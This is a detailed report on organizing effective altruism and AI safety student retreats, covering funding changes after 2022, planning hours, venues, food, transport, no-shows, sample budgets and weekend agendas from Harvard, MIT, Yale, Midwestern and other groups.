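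Some groups may still have stopped running retreats because their organizers lost their pay. In a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's explanation of the change, one student who ran a group alone wrote that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had been "a game changer". A student in that position who has to take a paid job instead will probably have few evenings left to plan a retreat.

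The AI safety groups followed in July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its university program and passed most of them to Kairos. Open Philanthropy hadn't seen a clear candidate to take them on before, and it thought Kairos could support organizers more actively. Kairos published its plans on July 22 and expected groups to get about as much funding as before. Kairos says its earlier mentoring program started inside the Centre's groups team, so it already had some experience with organizers.

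A student group looking for expenses money, including money for a retreat, would therefore have applied to different places at different times:

| Period | EA group | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to December 2024 | Open Philanthropy or the Centre | Open Philanthropy |
| January to July 2025 | The Centre | Open Philanthropy |
| Since July 2025 | The Centre | Kairos |

The Harvard and MIT groups have had far more money than these small grants suggest. According to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, the initiative was awarded $1.17 million in October 2024 for the two groups' operating costs. Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students, and $387,741 for similar work that included support for both groups.

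Open Philanthropy paid a further $78,000 for a multi-day workshop for people who run university AI groups. At the Centre's rate, that would send 520 students on a two-night retreat. The comparison is a bit unfair, since organizers may have had to fly in, but it gives some idea of the difference in cost. The published descriptions of these grants don't list a separate amount for the weekends in Essex, so another group can't use them to work out what a retreat like that costs.

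Open Philanthropy was also funding Kairos's growth. According to Good Ventures, Kairos received $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates the grant to October 2024, almost two years before the $50 million from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving.

When Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, Topaz announced that the workshops would pause, probably until March or April 2026. They were running again by the summer, when Kairos had so many strong applicants that it had to hold events more often. Topaz had argued that the workshops cost about the same per participant as SPAR, Kairos's remote research mentoring program, which is surprisingly cheap for an event that includes lodging. Kairos now considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard the case for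 AI safety to start working on it full-time. But it wrote this while advertising jobs on a new workshops team, and it gave no separate results for the workshops.

Money for AI safety is plentiful again. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described dozens of philanthropists hoping to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, with too few people to decide where it should go. Someone planning an AI safety retreat in late 2026 may soon be in much the same position as an EA organizer in early 2022, while EA organizers still have to work within the $150 limit.

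### How the retreats themselves changed

Nobody seems to have counted retreats year by year or recorded their prices and locations, so any comparison of before and after November 2022 rests on scattered examples. Farestvedt's 15 retreats come closest to proper data. Almost half of them received their funding before the collapse, but Farestvedt reports all 15 together.

This makes it hard to say whether fees are new. Six of the 15 retreats in Farestvedt's sample charged one, and the average was about $45. The Global Challenges Project's $35 charge and the Bath students' self-funded last day are more recent. Fees may well have spread because budgets got tighter, but all six retreats that charged in the sample could have had their grants before FTX failed.

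**Cheaper venues** are probably a return to old habits, and the free spending of 2022 looks like the exception. Farestvedt advises organizers to rent an inexpensive house and make it cosy, with candles for example, rather than pay for somewhere fancier. Yale's early retreats had also been inexpensive, costing the Centre less than $80 a person, though some lasted only one night.

The move towards subject workshops probably began too early for FTX's collapse to have caused it, since Harvard's separate AI safety group dates from the spring of 2022. The collapse may have affected which events survived, because the Centre's events team wanted to expand its support for events on existential risk while cutting grants for small community retreats. Students' interest has also encouraged the move towards workshops. Kairos went from supporting 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and applications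 to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months.

Criticism explains some changes that a shortage of money doesn't. Levin withdrew the case for retreats for reasons other than their financial cost. Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduate organizers largely because of how the pay looked to other students, the kind of worry Rosenfeld had raised while funding was still plentiful.

A shortage of money would best explain any shift towards **one-day summits**, which are local events typically for 60 to 200 people. Nobody stays overnight, so an organizer can invite many more people for the same sum. But even a group with plenty of money might run a summit to reach people who are curious about EA and wouldn't give up a whole weekend for it.

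## Planning the people, place and budget

Once a group has funding, or has at least applied for it, organizers have to find a house, recruit suitable attendees, and arrange meals and transport home. Organizers who have estimated their time report spending between about 10 and 200 hours.

### How many hours it takes

The Harvard EA retreat of spring 2022 took relatively little time to plan. Replying to a reader, Levin estimated three or four hours for dealing with the retreat center, five or six for writing to attendees and about two for planning the programme. Levin's policy retreat in Washington took about 35 hours, partly because Levin had to find guests and keep in touch with them. At the Harvard retreat, the venue provided the meals, and the team didn't seek outside professionals, since the group already had plenty of enthusiastic members.

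The four-university Midwestern retreat that April took far longer to plan. Its six organizers, half of whom had no experience of EA retreats, met for an hour a week from December 30 to April 7. They counted about 16 hours of meetings and guessed that they spent another 80 preparing. If all six came to every meeting, the meetings took 96 person-hours and the total was around 175. They had to choose students from four groups, invite guests, buy supplies, and call restaurants near the house to find vegan food, nearly all of which Levin's team at Harvard had skipped.

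These figures don't seem to include work during the weekend. The Midwestern organizers found that greeting people and answering questions kept one of them busy for almost the whole retreat, while food and room setup kept another busy. That is easily more work than all of Levin's preparation for Harvard.

The Midwestern groups have since found a way to hold fewer large meetings. *Lessons from the Fifth Midwest Retreat* (Foerster, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizers from every university planned the 2025 retreat together and struggled to coordinate. In 2026 a small core team planned the retreat and wrote to one contact at each university. This was more efficient, but slightly fewer students came. The team had asked the contacts to advertise the retreat but had given them little to advertise it with, and it thought it had probably publicized the retreat poorly.

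### Picking a date

Yale's group, like Levin, preferred the start of the semester. It looked for three-day weekends, although other student groups wanted them for their own retreats. It avoided the days before classes began because some students would already have booked flights. McCurdy advises asking members which dates suit them before looking for a house.

A retreat for people who have just finished an intro fellowship can't happen early in the semester when they take it. Organizers can hold it at the start of the next semester instead, but then they have to recruit during a vacation, when students are harder to reach. Yale's organizers got around this one summer by calling members to catch up and mentioning the retreat on the call.

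McCurdy recommends staying only one night, because several Yale students became uneasy about their schoolwork on the second night, but Levin preferred two. Yale ran two retreats a year for people who already met often, and McCurdy thinks groups whose members don't know each other have more reason to stay longer.

Organizers also need to check the dates of other events. After a conference in Boston set its dates, the first Midwestern team moved its retreat back a month, which left it squeezed between that conference and one in London. In 2026 the Bath students went on their retreat straight after a London conference, where they had had so many one-on-ones that few wanted more. The organizers of the fifth Midwestern retreat couldn't find a guest who worked on global health, probably in part because the retreat clashed with the Spring Meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary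 Fund.

The date also has to leave the funder time to decide. The Bath group's grant came through only the day before the retreat, and kashedtakes now advises applying months ahead.

### Choosing the students

Organizers often wish afterward that they had been stricter about who came. Wasil's *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows* describes a two-day event for students from four Pennsylvania colleges, apparently the one whose schedule the Midwestern team later adapted. Wasil guessed that 40 to 50% of the intro fellows there were highly engaged, and thought that 80 or 90% would have made the retreat considerably better. At Bass Lake, Aiden and fellow organizers worked hard to get as many people as possible and later called this a mistake, because even one person who knew very little about EA could affect other people's talks and one-on-ones. They suggested an application followed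 by an interview.

A commenter who had been to many retreats, all outside the United States, was surprised by this. Nobody had ever interviewed them for one, and they thought getting new people excited was worth much more than slightly better networking for people already deep into EA. One of the organizers replied that intro fellowships and one-on-ones were better ways to reach newcomers, but agreed that some retreats should admit them.

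Most of the evidence for strict admissions comes from organizers and experienced attendees, who notice when a conversation has to go back to basics. Newcomers may get a lot out of the same conversation, and new members gained the most from the retreats that Farestvedt studied. Interviewing 25 applicants for 20 minutes each also takes more than eight hours, which is most of the time Levin spent on the whole Harvard retreat. For a group of ordinary size, asking people to finish the intro fellowship or attend a preparatory session first is probably enough.

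Students also need to prepare once they have a place at the retreat. Some students at the fifth Midwestern retreat hadn't thought about their goals or whom they wanted to meet until someone prompted them on arrival. The team had sent a preparation guide to the organizers at each university, but sending it directly to the students might work better.

McCurdy recommends personal messages over general announcements for recruiting attendees. Yale's committee divided up a list of dedicated members and wrote to each of them. The committee preferred each attendee to know at least one other person there, but not the whole group.

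A retreat can also be too small. Nine people was too few for Bath because they all knew each other already, and kashedtakes thought they might have got more out of joining another university's group. But *We ran an AI timelines retreat* guesses that one benefit of the weekend would have been much weaker with more than 15 people.

### Finding guests

Finding guests takes time, especially away from the cities where many people work on these problems. The Bass Lake organizers had 13 non-students, and said finding them was fairly easy because they were near San Francisco and Berkeley. Foerster and colleagues got nine after months of writing to people. Wasil's retreat had four, but two worked on policy and two on building the EA movement, so nobody there could tell students about a job in AI safety or biosecurity research.

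It makes sense to list the subjects students most want to ask about, then write to several possible guests for each. The Bass Lake organizers advise choosing guests who are good company over famous or influential ones. Levin thought it was fine for guests to come for only a few hours. When the careers adviser for the first Midwestern retreat caught COVID, the adviser led the workshops remotely, and students still found them valuable.

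Some organizers never ask outside speakers to come. kashedtakes would have liked one at Bath but didn't contact anyone, and admits to having had no good reason apart from nerves.

### The house

Yale EA looked for houses with one room big enough for everybody and somewhere to walk. It wanted at least one bed for every two people, and preferably three for every four. Some students are happy to sleep on a couch for a night, but in the fall of 2019, four out of 17 said they weren't willing to go without a bed, so organizers need to ask on the sign-up form. Yale EA also learned to assign beds in advance. It reports that when people chose their own sleeping places, some ended up with worse ones because they hadn't found anyone to share a bed with.

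Distance causes the most trouble. Bass Lake is three hours' drive from Berkeley, so the trip used up most of Friday evening, and some students and guests missed about half of the retreat because of the distance. The lake was beautiful, but it rained all weekend and people mostly stayed indoors. The organizers would now choose somewhere about an hour away, but not much closer, because they worried that people who could commute would miss the late nights when friendships form. EA Indonesia, a national group, held its retreat in a hostel in central Jakarta in April 2025. A few people commuted, and only half of the participants came on the first night, though the group attributed this to their schedules.

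A listing can also leave out something the programme depends on. Bath's house had such slow internet that students couldn't start on the applications they had just planned. At one of Yale's houses, standing outside counted as loitering and risked a large fee, so everyone stayed indoors for the entire retreat. Each group could have discovered its problem by asking the owner a few questions before booking.

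A cheap house is usually good enough. *On retreats* advises organizers to get the venue right but not to worry about it being fancy. If the only house available looks luxurious, the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests explaining the choice to attendees, who often wonder whether the money could have done more good elsewhere. But *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* describes a free retreat where most people slept in dormitories, and its organizer would charge for tickets next time and pay for more single and double rooms.

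### Food and rides

Students cook at about 60% of the retreats Farestvedt studied. This saves money, and some interviewees said unprompted that cooking together had brought them closer. The Centre warns that a few people can end up doing all the work, so it helps to have a list of who cooks and who washes up.

Organizers often order too little food or order it too late. The Bass Lake retreat nearly ran out of food on Saturday night. For its two-night spring retreat, the Yale group bought what a restaurant recommended for 18 people and ran short. It had also tried to book a grocery delivery two days ahead and found no slots left. The group now recommends ordering at least a week in advance and making one person responsible for checking that the order has been placed.

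Renting a bus is the simplest way to move a large group. For a weekend policy workshop in Essex, Harvard's AI safety group (HAIST) listed pick-up times on an information page, *AI Policy Workshop*, and asked anyone who needed other transport to get in touch. Smaller groups tend to use cars. Yale's group assigned each person to a car and set a time when it would leave, even if someone was late. It started doing this after some students left belongings behind in a rushed departure. It had also struggled to get any rides back to campus from a rural house.

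A lack of transport can also keep people away. Foerster and colleagues wrote that they had no real trouble getting people to the fifth Midwestern retreat, but a commenter said that two or three University of Michigan students had wanted to go and couldn't because their group had no money to rent a car. Foerster replied that the team would have paid for one if it had known that more than one person wanted to come. Asking about transport on the application form, and noting that help is available, would probably have solved this.

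### Running the weekend

Levin warns that one person can't run both the sessions and the logistics, because whoever is driving to pick up lunch can't lead a workshop. The first Midwestern team had about one organizer for every six guests and still wanted more help. It thought the extra people would only need to do routine jobs reliably, not know much about the programme. Students are usually happy to help if someone asks them to do something specific, such as rinsing the dishes.

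Even with enough organizers, work can be shared unevenly or left undone. In Indonesia, one person did most of the planning, and a logistics volunteer later said the volunteers could have done much of it. At Bass Lake, the organizers agreed that event insurance was a high priority and tried a few times to get it, but held the retreat without it. Towards the end, they began recording their meetings and using Claude Code, an AI system, to list the tasks, which they thought kept things from getting lost. They also slept badly during the retreat and probably made mistakes because of it.

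### People who don't turn up

Fifty people registered for the Harvard retreat, and about 32 came. One-day events can also lose more than a third of their registrants. Sargent (2025), in *EA Summit*, reports that 87 of the 133 people who registered for an event in Santiago, Chile, attended.

Levin recommends accepting slightly more people than the house can hold, confirming most places at least two weeks ahead and sending plenty of reminders in the last week. If 25 students sign up and each has an 80% chance of coming, 20 will come on average, and there is about a one in ten chance that 23 or more will. But friends who share a car or a deadline tend to drop out together, so very high and very low turnouts are both more likely than they would be if students dropped out independently. A few spare air mattresses are a cheap way to provide extra beds if turnout is high.

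Some groups charge a fee to make people take their place seriously. EA Indonesia charged about $3 and believed this reduced no-shows. Yale saw no significant difference in attendance when it cut its fee from $50 to $25. This suggests that a small fee works about as well as a large one, though it doesn't show what would happen with no fee. Yale also let people pay less if the fee would have kept them away.

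### When something goes wrong

An organizer of the first Midwestern retreat tested positive for COVID the day before it began, and the other organizers divided up that person's sessions. On Sunday morning two more people tested positive. The team isolated them, moved everyone else outdoors and dropped the rest of the programme, which was meant to help students keep to their plans once home. The team wasn't prepared for this, and its feedback survey also suffered, with 30 replies before the retreat and 15 afterwards.

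The organizers had never properly discussed what they would do if a student got sick, because they found it too unpleasant to think about. They could have decided in an hour where a sick student should wait, who would drive them home, which sessions could move outside, and when to send the survey if everyone left early.

Smaller problems are easier to handle. When the internet failed at Bath, the students read a blog post together and discussed it. This went well enough that kashedtakes now recommends preparing backup sessions.

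### What retreats have cost

The best figures for student retreats come from the final budgets that Farestvedt collected. A commenter on *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* divided the median grant to a university retreat, $2,061, by the median attendance of 15 and got $137 a person. This is approximate, since the retreat with the median grant may not have had the median attendance. On average, 60% of the total budget was spent on the venue.

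The real costs were higher, because Farestvedt's sums leave out the value of organizers' time and whatever groups paid for themselves, including what they covered with the fees that 40% of the retreats charged. Almost half of the grants predate FTX's collapse, so some of the prices are also years out of date.

One of the figures for national retreats must be wrong. Farestvedt gives a median grant of $6,202 and a mean of $2,755. At least half of the grants must be at least as large as the median, so the mean would be at least $3,101 even if the rest were zero. The median is probably more reliable, because it works out to a plausible $214 a person.

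The costs of individual retreats vary even more:

| Retreat | Who came | Cost per person | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, fall 2018, one night | About 18 students | About $108 | All spending |
| Yale, spring 2019, two nights | About 18 students | About $89 | All spending |
| Yale, fall 2019, one night | 17 students | About $98 | All spending |
| Bass Lake, 2026, two nights | 50 students and 13 others | About $238 | All spending |
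| France, 2025 | 65 community members | €156 | Includes the organizer's time |
| Belgium, 2023, one night | 18 community members | €11 | Food only |
| Belgium, 2024, two nights | 17 community members | €18 | Food only |

Yale's two-night retreat was the cheapest of its three, so an extra night doesn't have to cost much if the house and rides are cheap. The Bass Lake organizers rented three houses. A one-time grant from the Centre provided $13,000 of their roughly $15,000 in funding.

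The French and Belgian retreats were for EA community members in general, not students. The French figure comes from another commenter on *Against (most) community retreats*. The Belgian figures come from Jeroen's *A small case for small events*, and are so low because a volunteer lent the group a house, a garden and a large tent. Only five to eight people stayed overnight each time, and most slept in the living room. A student group could do something similar if a member's friend or relative lent it a big house, but it couldn't count on that every year.

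### A budget for 20 students

Suppose 20 students, including the organizers, go away for two nights to a house within an hour of campus. There are no overnight guests and no fee, and the organizers are unpaid. The prices below are invented, so a real group would need to get its own quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| House | Two nights at $800, with cleaning and tax | $1,600 |
| Food | Six meals each at $5, mostly home-cooked, including snacks | $600 |
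| Transport | Five cars of four people, $40 per car each way | $400 |
| Supplies | A few air mattresses, printing and name tags | $100 |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $270 |
| **Total** | | **$2,970** |

This comes to $148.50 a student, just under the Centre's $150 limit for EA groups. Excluding the reserve, the house is 59% of the budget, close to Farestvedt's average.

The next table shows what happens if some students cancel on the last day, after the organizers have paid for the house and the food, or if the only house available costs $1,200 a night. In these cases, the organizers leave the reserve unspent and use only as many cars as the group needs. About 13 students would come if the group had Harvard's no-show rate.

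| What happens | Total spent | Cost per student who comes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 come | $2,700 | $135 |
| 16 come | $2,620 | $164 |
| 13 come | $2,620 | $202 |
| All 20 come, house costs $1,200 a night | $3,500 | $175 |
| 13 come, house costs $1,200 a night | $3,420 | $263 |

Losing seven students saves only $80, because the organizers pay for beds whether or not they are used. Spending an evening calling people who haven't confirmed would therefore help more than looking for cheaper groceries. With the more expensive house and a 10% reserve, the budget rises to $3,850, which is $850 over the Centre's limit. A fee of $42.50 per student would cover the difference and is close to the average fee at the retreats Farestvedt studied.

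Accepting 25 students for these 20 places would protect against cancellations. If all 25 came, the group would need five more places to sleep. The extra food and two more cars would cost about $310, slightly more than the group's reserve.

The largest cost missing from this budget is the organizers' time. At $15 an hour, Levin's 35 hours for the Washington retreat would come to $525. The Midwestern team's roughly 175 hours would come to about $2,600, nearly as much as all the other costs combined. A retreat center that charged $300 more than a rented house but saved the organizers 25 hours of shopping and cooking would be good value, because each hour saved would cost $12. But the sample budget is only $30 under the Centre's limit, so the group would have to find the extra money itself or do the shopping and cooking.

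## Filling the weekend: agendas of general and AI safety retreats

A two-night retreat gives organizers about 25 waking hours to schedule or leave free. At Harvard's EA retreat in spring 2022, organizers filled the time mostly with activities that needed little preparation.

### Harvard's weekend

People arrived on Friday evening, talked, and played board games such as Pandemic. On Saturday morning they had an opening session, then went hiking or kept talking. In each of three afternoon rounds, they could attend a session or walk with one other person. The first round offered an "updating session" and an AI policy workshop, the second offered a concept swap and a forecasting workshop, and the third repeated the AI policy workshop. After dinner they held Hamming circles, in which small groups help each member with a personal problem, and then moved to a hot tub and a fire pit. They walked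 and talked again on Sunday morning. In the afternoon they thought about their careers, held a closing session and left.

Levin described this as a pared-down programme for organizers short of time. It also depended on having plenty of members who would discuss EA without scheduled sessions, which a group of near-strangers might not have done.

An opening session usually includes introductions, an explanation of the weekend's purpose, and advice on getting the most out of it. *Review of CZEA "Intense EA Weekend" retreat* recommends using these early hours to set standards for discussion, such as asking when something is unclear and treating a disagreement as a problem to solve together. The Czech organizers also plan activities that mix newcomers with senior members, who would otherwise tend to stay in separate groups. A guest at the first Midwestern retreat wanted the organizers to be clearer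 about what they expected from people at each stage. On Friday night, for example, an organizer can say that people only need to get to know each other and don't have to sort out their careers yet.

### What people do in the sessions

In a concept swap, people usually pair up and each teaches the other an idea they find useful, such as comparative advantage or natural selection. After a few minutes they change partners. This suits a mixed group, because a biology student who is new to EA can teach something to someone who has read far more about it. Levin didn't describe the updating session, but in EA "updating" means changing how confident you are when you get new evidence, so people probably discussed what they had changed their minds about.

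In a forecasting workshop, people write down how likely they think various events are, compare their reasons and revise their numbers. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, so lower scores are better. A student who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so confident forecasts help only if they are right often enough. Most interesting events won't be settled by the end of a weekend retreat. Harvard's AI safety organizers used "pastcasting" in a forecasting group they started that fall. In pastcasting, people forecast something that has already happened without knowing the result, so they get their scores straight away.

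Hamming circles are named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. About four people take turns of perhaps 20 minutes each. On their turn, each person describes the most important problem in their work or life, often one they have been avoiding. A student might want to leave medicine and not know how to tell their parents, for example. The others ask questions and suggest things to try, then the group moves on, whether or not it has found an answer. It helps to remind everyone at the start, even people who have done this before, that they are there to help the person whose turn it is, because it's tempting to respond to someone's problem with a long story about your own.

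Career reflection can be an hour in which everyone writes or maps out their options. Levin was less sure about the value of solo writing than about walks. According to *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem*, the organizers paired a career workshop with "sprints", in which people started on tasks from the workshop, because people tend to forget their lists of next steps once they get home. At Bass Lake, Aiden and fellow organizers found it hard to get a whole crowd to open their laptops and write down next steps. It worked better to ask people individually or to make it part of a structured session.

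For the closing session, Levin recommends a round of thanks, in which people say how someone else made their weekend better. At the Midwestern retreat, this session began with a short talk, and the organizers advise thanking anyone whom nobody else has mentioned. They thought people really appreciated the session, but its average rating was only 3.2 out of 5, so some people may have enjoyed it less than they let on. A panel of professionals got the highest average rating of any session, 4 out of 5, but was also among the least valuable experiences named in the comments. With at most 15 replies, these ratings are weak evidence.

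### Leaving time free

Levin's team thought casual time was probably very valuable, and the hikes and walks gave people a lot of it. When enough attendees already care about EA, it comes up anyway, and they can talk about the part that bothers them. Walks also split people into small groups, because it's hard for more than three people to hold one conversation on a path.

The first Midwestern team learned this by scheduling too much. It had gone through its draft agenda in order, imagining how each part would feel and checking whether anything valuable came too late in the day. It still scheduled lightning talks, which last only a few minutes each, for 9 p.m. one night because it considered them low-stakes. The talks never happened because people wanted to relax. The team also had to cancel a few other events, besides those it lost to COVID.

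Cancelling an event because few people turn up wastes the preparation, and the team worried that it also makes the rest of the programme look less worthwhile. Organizers also spend the weekend running around setting up rooms. The team had stressed that every event was optional, but thought attendees might still have felt they had somewhere else to be, which would have cut short the spontaneous conversations the team most wanted.

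It didn't recommend planning as little as possible, since people with nothing to do can feel adrift. It suggested a shared message channel where anyone can propose an activity and say what would make it happen, such as a game of Dungeons & Dragons if three people like the message. This lets attendees fill gaps in the schedule without committing the organizers to anything.

Four years later, the Bass Lake organizers made a similar mistake with talks. They scheduled seven hours of them with one 30-minute break. There was plenty of social time in the evening, but many people were too tired to enjoy it. The organizers now recommend fewer lectures, long breaks between them, and games or hikes during the day, before everyone is exhausted.

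The Bass Lake team fit in more talks by running an introductory and an advanced talk at the same time, and was pleased with how this worked. A week later, the fifth Midwestern retreat also ran talks in parallel, but its organizers later decided this had been a bad idea. Foerster and colleagues explained that the best talks were so much better than the rest that adding one more hardly mattered. They now think a talk should be clearly better than the one-on-ones or small-group discussions people could have instead. The two teams were probably solving different problems. Bass Lake had many newcomers and many experienced people, with fewer in between, so a single talk would have bored or lost half the audience. The Midwestern team mainly wanted to get more out of a limited number of slots.

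All of this comes from feedback forms and organizers' impressions, and nobody seems to have run the same retreat with two different schedules. But three teams later regretted scheduling so much, while Levin's retreat had the emptiest programme and its organizer made no similar complaint.

### What changes when the subject is AI safety

General and AI safety retreats overlap in content. Harvard's general retreat, for example, offered an AI policy workshop twice in one afternoon. The main difference is that AI safety retreats usually have more material to learn and bring in outside experts to teach it.

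UCLA's effective altruism group devoted a weekend retreat in 2022 to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Three graduate students and nine undergraduates attended from UCLA, Harvard and two other University of California campuses. They began with structured debates and presentations, then spent most of Saturday writing reports, alone or in teams, on how they expected AI to develop. On Sunday the organizers used peer pressure to get them to apply for AI safety opportunities or start a project.

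The report was a clever choice of exercise because it gave people a reason to keep asking each other questions. The organizers thought it had kept conversations focused and that such a small group made everyone easier to approach. All the attendees found the weekend valuable.

Most attendees predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, would arrive in under 15 years. A new paper from Google's DeepMind had strongly influenced them. It described Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. The organizers admitted that people who expected slower progress were underrepresented, and wished they had invited more skeptical machine learning experts. One reader was harsher, pointing out that the group had no postdocs, industry researchers or professors. In that reader's experience, people who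 build AI for practical use run into strange, unpublished failures that make them more doubtful about fast progress.

Forecasts of under 15 years look much less bold in late 2026 than they did then. But that doesn't make the group's agreement good evidence, because 12 people who were mostly planning AI safety careers could have agreed on a bad forecast just as easily.

Debates are one way to bring out more disagreement. BlueDot Impact assigned positions at its *Context Week*, so someone had to argue each side whatever they believed. The Bass Lake team held two hour-long debates between guests, one on whether forecasting is useful and one on whether people who build the EA community should prioritize AI safety. The audience voted for a winner and wrote down which ideas had persuaded them. A guest who holds the unpopular view is probably better than a student assigned to it, since the guest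 will have answers to follow-up questions.

### The Harvard and MIT weekends

The Harvard and MIT AI safety groups held two retreats in the fall of 2022, where students from the intro fellowship met the facilitators of their reading groups, mentors from a new research programme, and outside guests. The guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, Open Philanthropy, the Global Challenges Project and Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong. They gave talks, answered questions and met students individually. The organizers reported that several students were more likely to pursue AI safety careers afterwards.

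Later weekends varied more in subject. The announcement of the Washington workshop in February 2023 lists reading and discussion sessions on topics such as how governments could influence AI through the hardware, algorithms and data it depends on, and whether advanced AI will concentrate power in one place or spread it among several. MAIA, the MIT group, has also run workshops where people replicate published papers or build a transformer from scratch (the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots). These exercises need long blocks of time and some programming skill, so they would suit few general EA retreats.

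The April 2025 weekend leaned towards research. CAIAC, Columbia's group, lists six speakers. Two were professors, David Bau of Northeastern and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin. Kevin Liu came from the OpenAI team that prepares for severe risks from its models, and Neev Parikh from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The other two were Cody Rushing of Redwood Research and Sam Marks of Anthropic, who had organized the groups' large intro fellowship in 2022.

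In March 2026, speakers again came from Redwood and METR, along with Tzu Kit Chan of Atlas Computing, who advised on building the field. Each slide of Friday's talk on the chances of catastrophe changed an assumption, such as how governments regulated AI. Nobody can check the resulting forecasts, but the exercise makes people notice which assumptions their fears depend on. edwardf8 wrote that many speakers thought AI might automate research within two or three years. Much of the work they presented was about problems that may not have appeared yet, such as detecting a model that secretly works against its users.

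The student learned a lot from the talks but still thought people paid too little attention to outcomes other than extinction caused by superhuman AI. This is a milder version of the problem at UCLA. edwardf8 was able to argue with people at the Harvard and MIT weekend, but nearly all the speakers had already chosen to work on AI safety. An organizer who wants to test the arguments properly could invite a researcher who finds them unconvincing to give one of the talks.

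### Two Saturdays compared

*Overnight Workshops* describes two slightly longer retreats a year, from Friday evening to Monday morning, run by CAISH, an AI safety group in Cambridge, England. They include professional talks, small-group discussions, speed meetings, walkthroughs of research, and time to socialize and go outdoors. Past speakers have come from DeepMind and from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. CAISH pays for food and lodging.

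*Workshop Schedule*, an hour-by-hour plan for an AI safety workshop, also runs from Friday to Monday. It lists no host or date, but the guest list includes the British government's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, so it must have been written after Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The table compares its Saturday with Harvard's. Levin gave the order of Harvard's sessions but no clock times, so Harvard's hours and meal breaks are guesses. The aims are also an interpretation of what each session is good for.

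| Time | Harvard EA retreat | Main aim | AI safety workshop | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Breakfast | Friendship | Breakfast | Friendship |
| 10:30 | Opening session | Shared expectations | Short kick-off, then small groups with guests | Subject knowledge |
| 12:00 | Hikes or free time | Friendship | One-on-ones | Career planning |
| 1:00 | Lunch | Friendship | Lunch | Friendship |
| 2:00 | Walks, updating session or AI policy | Friendship or clearer thinking | Group walk or long break | Rest and friendship |
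| 3:00 | Walks, concept swap or forecasting | Friendship or new skills | Small groups with different guests | Subject knowledge |
| 4:15 | Walks or AI policy | Friendship or subject knowledge | One-on-ones | Career planning |
| 5:30 | Free time | Friendship | Talk and questions with prominent guests | Subject knowledge |
| 6:30 | Free time | Friendship | Reflection | Forming your own view |
| 7:00 | Dinner | Friendship | Dinner | Friendship |
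| 8:00 | Hamming circles | Help with personal problems | Lightning talks on anything but work | Friendship |
| 9:00 onwards | Hot tub and fire pit | Friendship | Games | Friendship |

The Harvard organizers considered none of the afternoon sessions essential, so a student could have spent every round on a walk. A student who did the same at the AI safety workshop would have missed most of the guests. Lectures still take up little of the workshop, which has three hours of talks with questions, three hours of small-group discussions with guests and three and a half hours of one-on-ones over the whole weekend. The Bass Lake retreat had more than six hours of talks in a single stretch.

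The workshop holds its Hamming circles on Sunday night, after the closing session. By then people have known each other for two days, which should make it easier to admit to a serious problem. The circles last 90 minutes, which gives each person in a group of four a bit over 20 minutes. The Sunday night slot is possible only because the coach doesn't leave until Monday morning. A retreat that ends on Sunday afternoon has to hold the circles on Saturday, as Harvard did.

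The choice of guests also affects which careers students hear about. Five of the 15 guest places in the small-group discussions went to people from grantmaking organizations, including three from Coefficient Giving. That was useful for students who wanted to start something or become grantmakers, but those hoping to do technical research had fewer guests to choose from.

### The Global Challenges Project's workshops

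The Global Challenges Project runs similar three-day workshops for students from any campus. *Global Challenges Project Existential Risk Workshop* advertised an earlier version, a free workshop held in Berkeley over Thanksgiving for students interested in effective altruism. It covered existential risks from AI and biotechnology, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. By 2025 the project was open to students who weren't yet sure how much either subject mattered.

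The Global Challenges Project assigns all participants reading before its three-day workshop so that they know the basics. At the workshop, they get an overview of both fields, hear from professionals, and receive career advice. The stated aim is to help students work out where they stand, so a well-argued "no" would be an acceptable result.

Informal time with guest speakers may matter as much as their talks. In *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, a Williams College student recalls four experts who presented their research and then stayed for hours to chat. It was the student's first contact with EA outside Williams. Such conversations are harder to get at a small college than at Harvard or MIT, where students can meet researchers on an ordinary weekday.

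Kairos has kept the format. Its June 2026 workshop in Oxford, listed on the EA *Opportunities Board*, ran from Friday to Monday and added AI governance to the subjects. Topaz thinks workshops like these are especially good for generalists and people without a technical background. Kairos also wanted the new director to know enough to present on both subjects and answer difficult questions. So a participant can start with little knowledge, but has only three days for two large fields. Someone who has already finished an AI safety intro fellowship would probably learn more about AI from a Harvard and MIT weekend.

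### Four days in place of eight weeks

In October 2022, an organizer at Tufts University tried to replace the intro fellowship with a single four-day retreat by the sea in Maine. The organizer estimated that only 2% to 10% of students who start a fellowship stay involved afterwards, and hoped the retreat would do better. Five newcomers attended, along with three students who already knew the basics, four organizers and facilitators, and four professionals. One professional stayed throughout and the others came for a day.

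After an evening of introductions, the newcomers covered most of the fellowship's material in one day. They discussed global health, animal welfare and AI, and estimated the chances that climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI would each cause an existential catastrophe this century. Later they each named the risk they thought was largest and joined a small group with people who had picked a different one. The next day covered EA in practice, with criticism of the movement, talks by the professionals and a career workshop. On the last day they made plans and thanked each other. These activities took up about half of the group's waking hours, and the rest went to cooking, board games and walks to a lighthouse.

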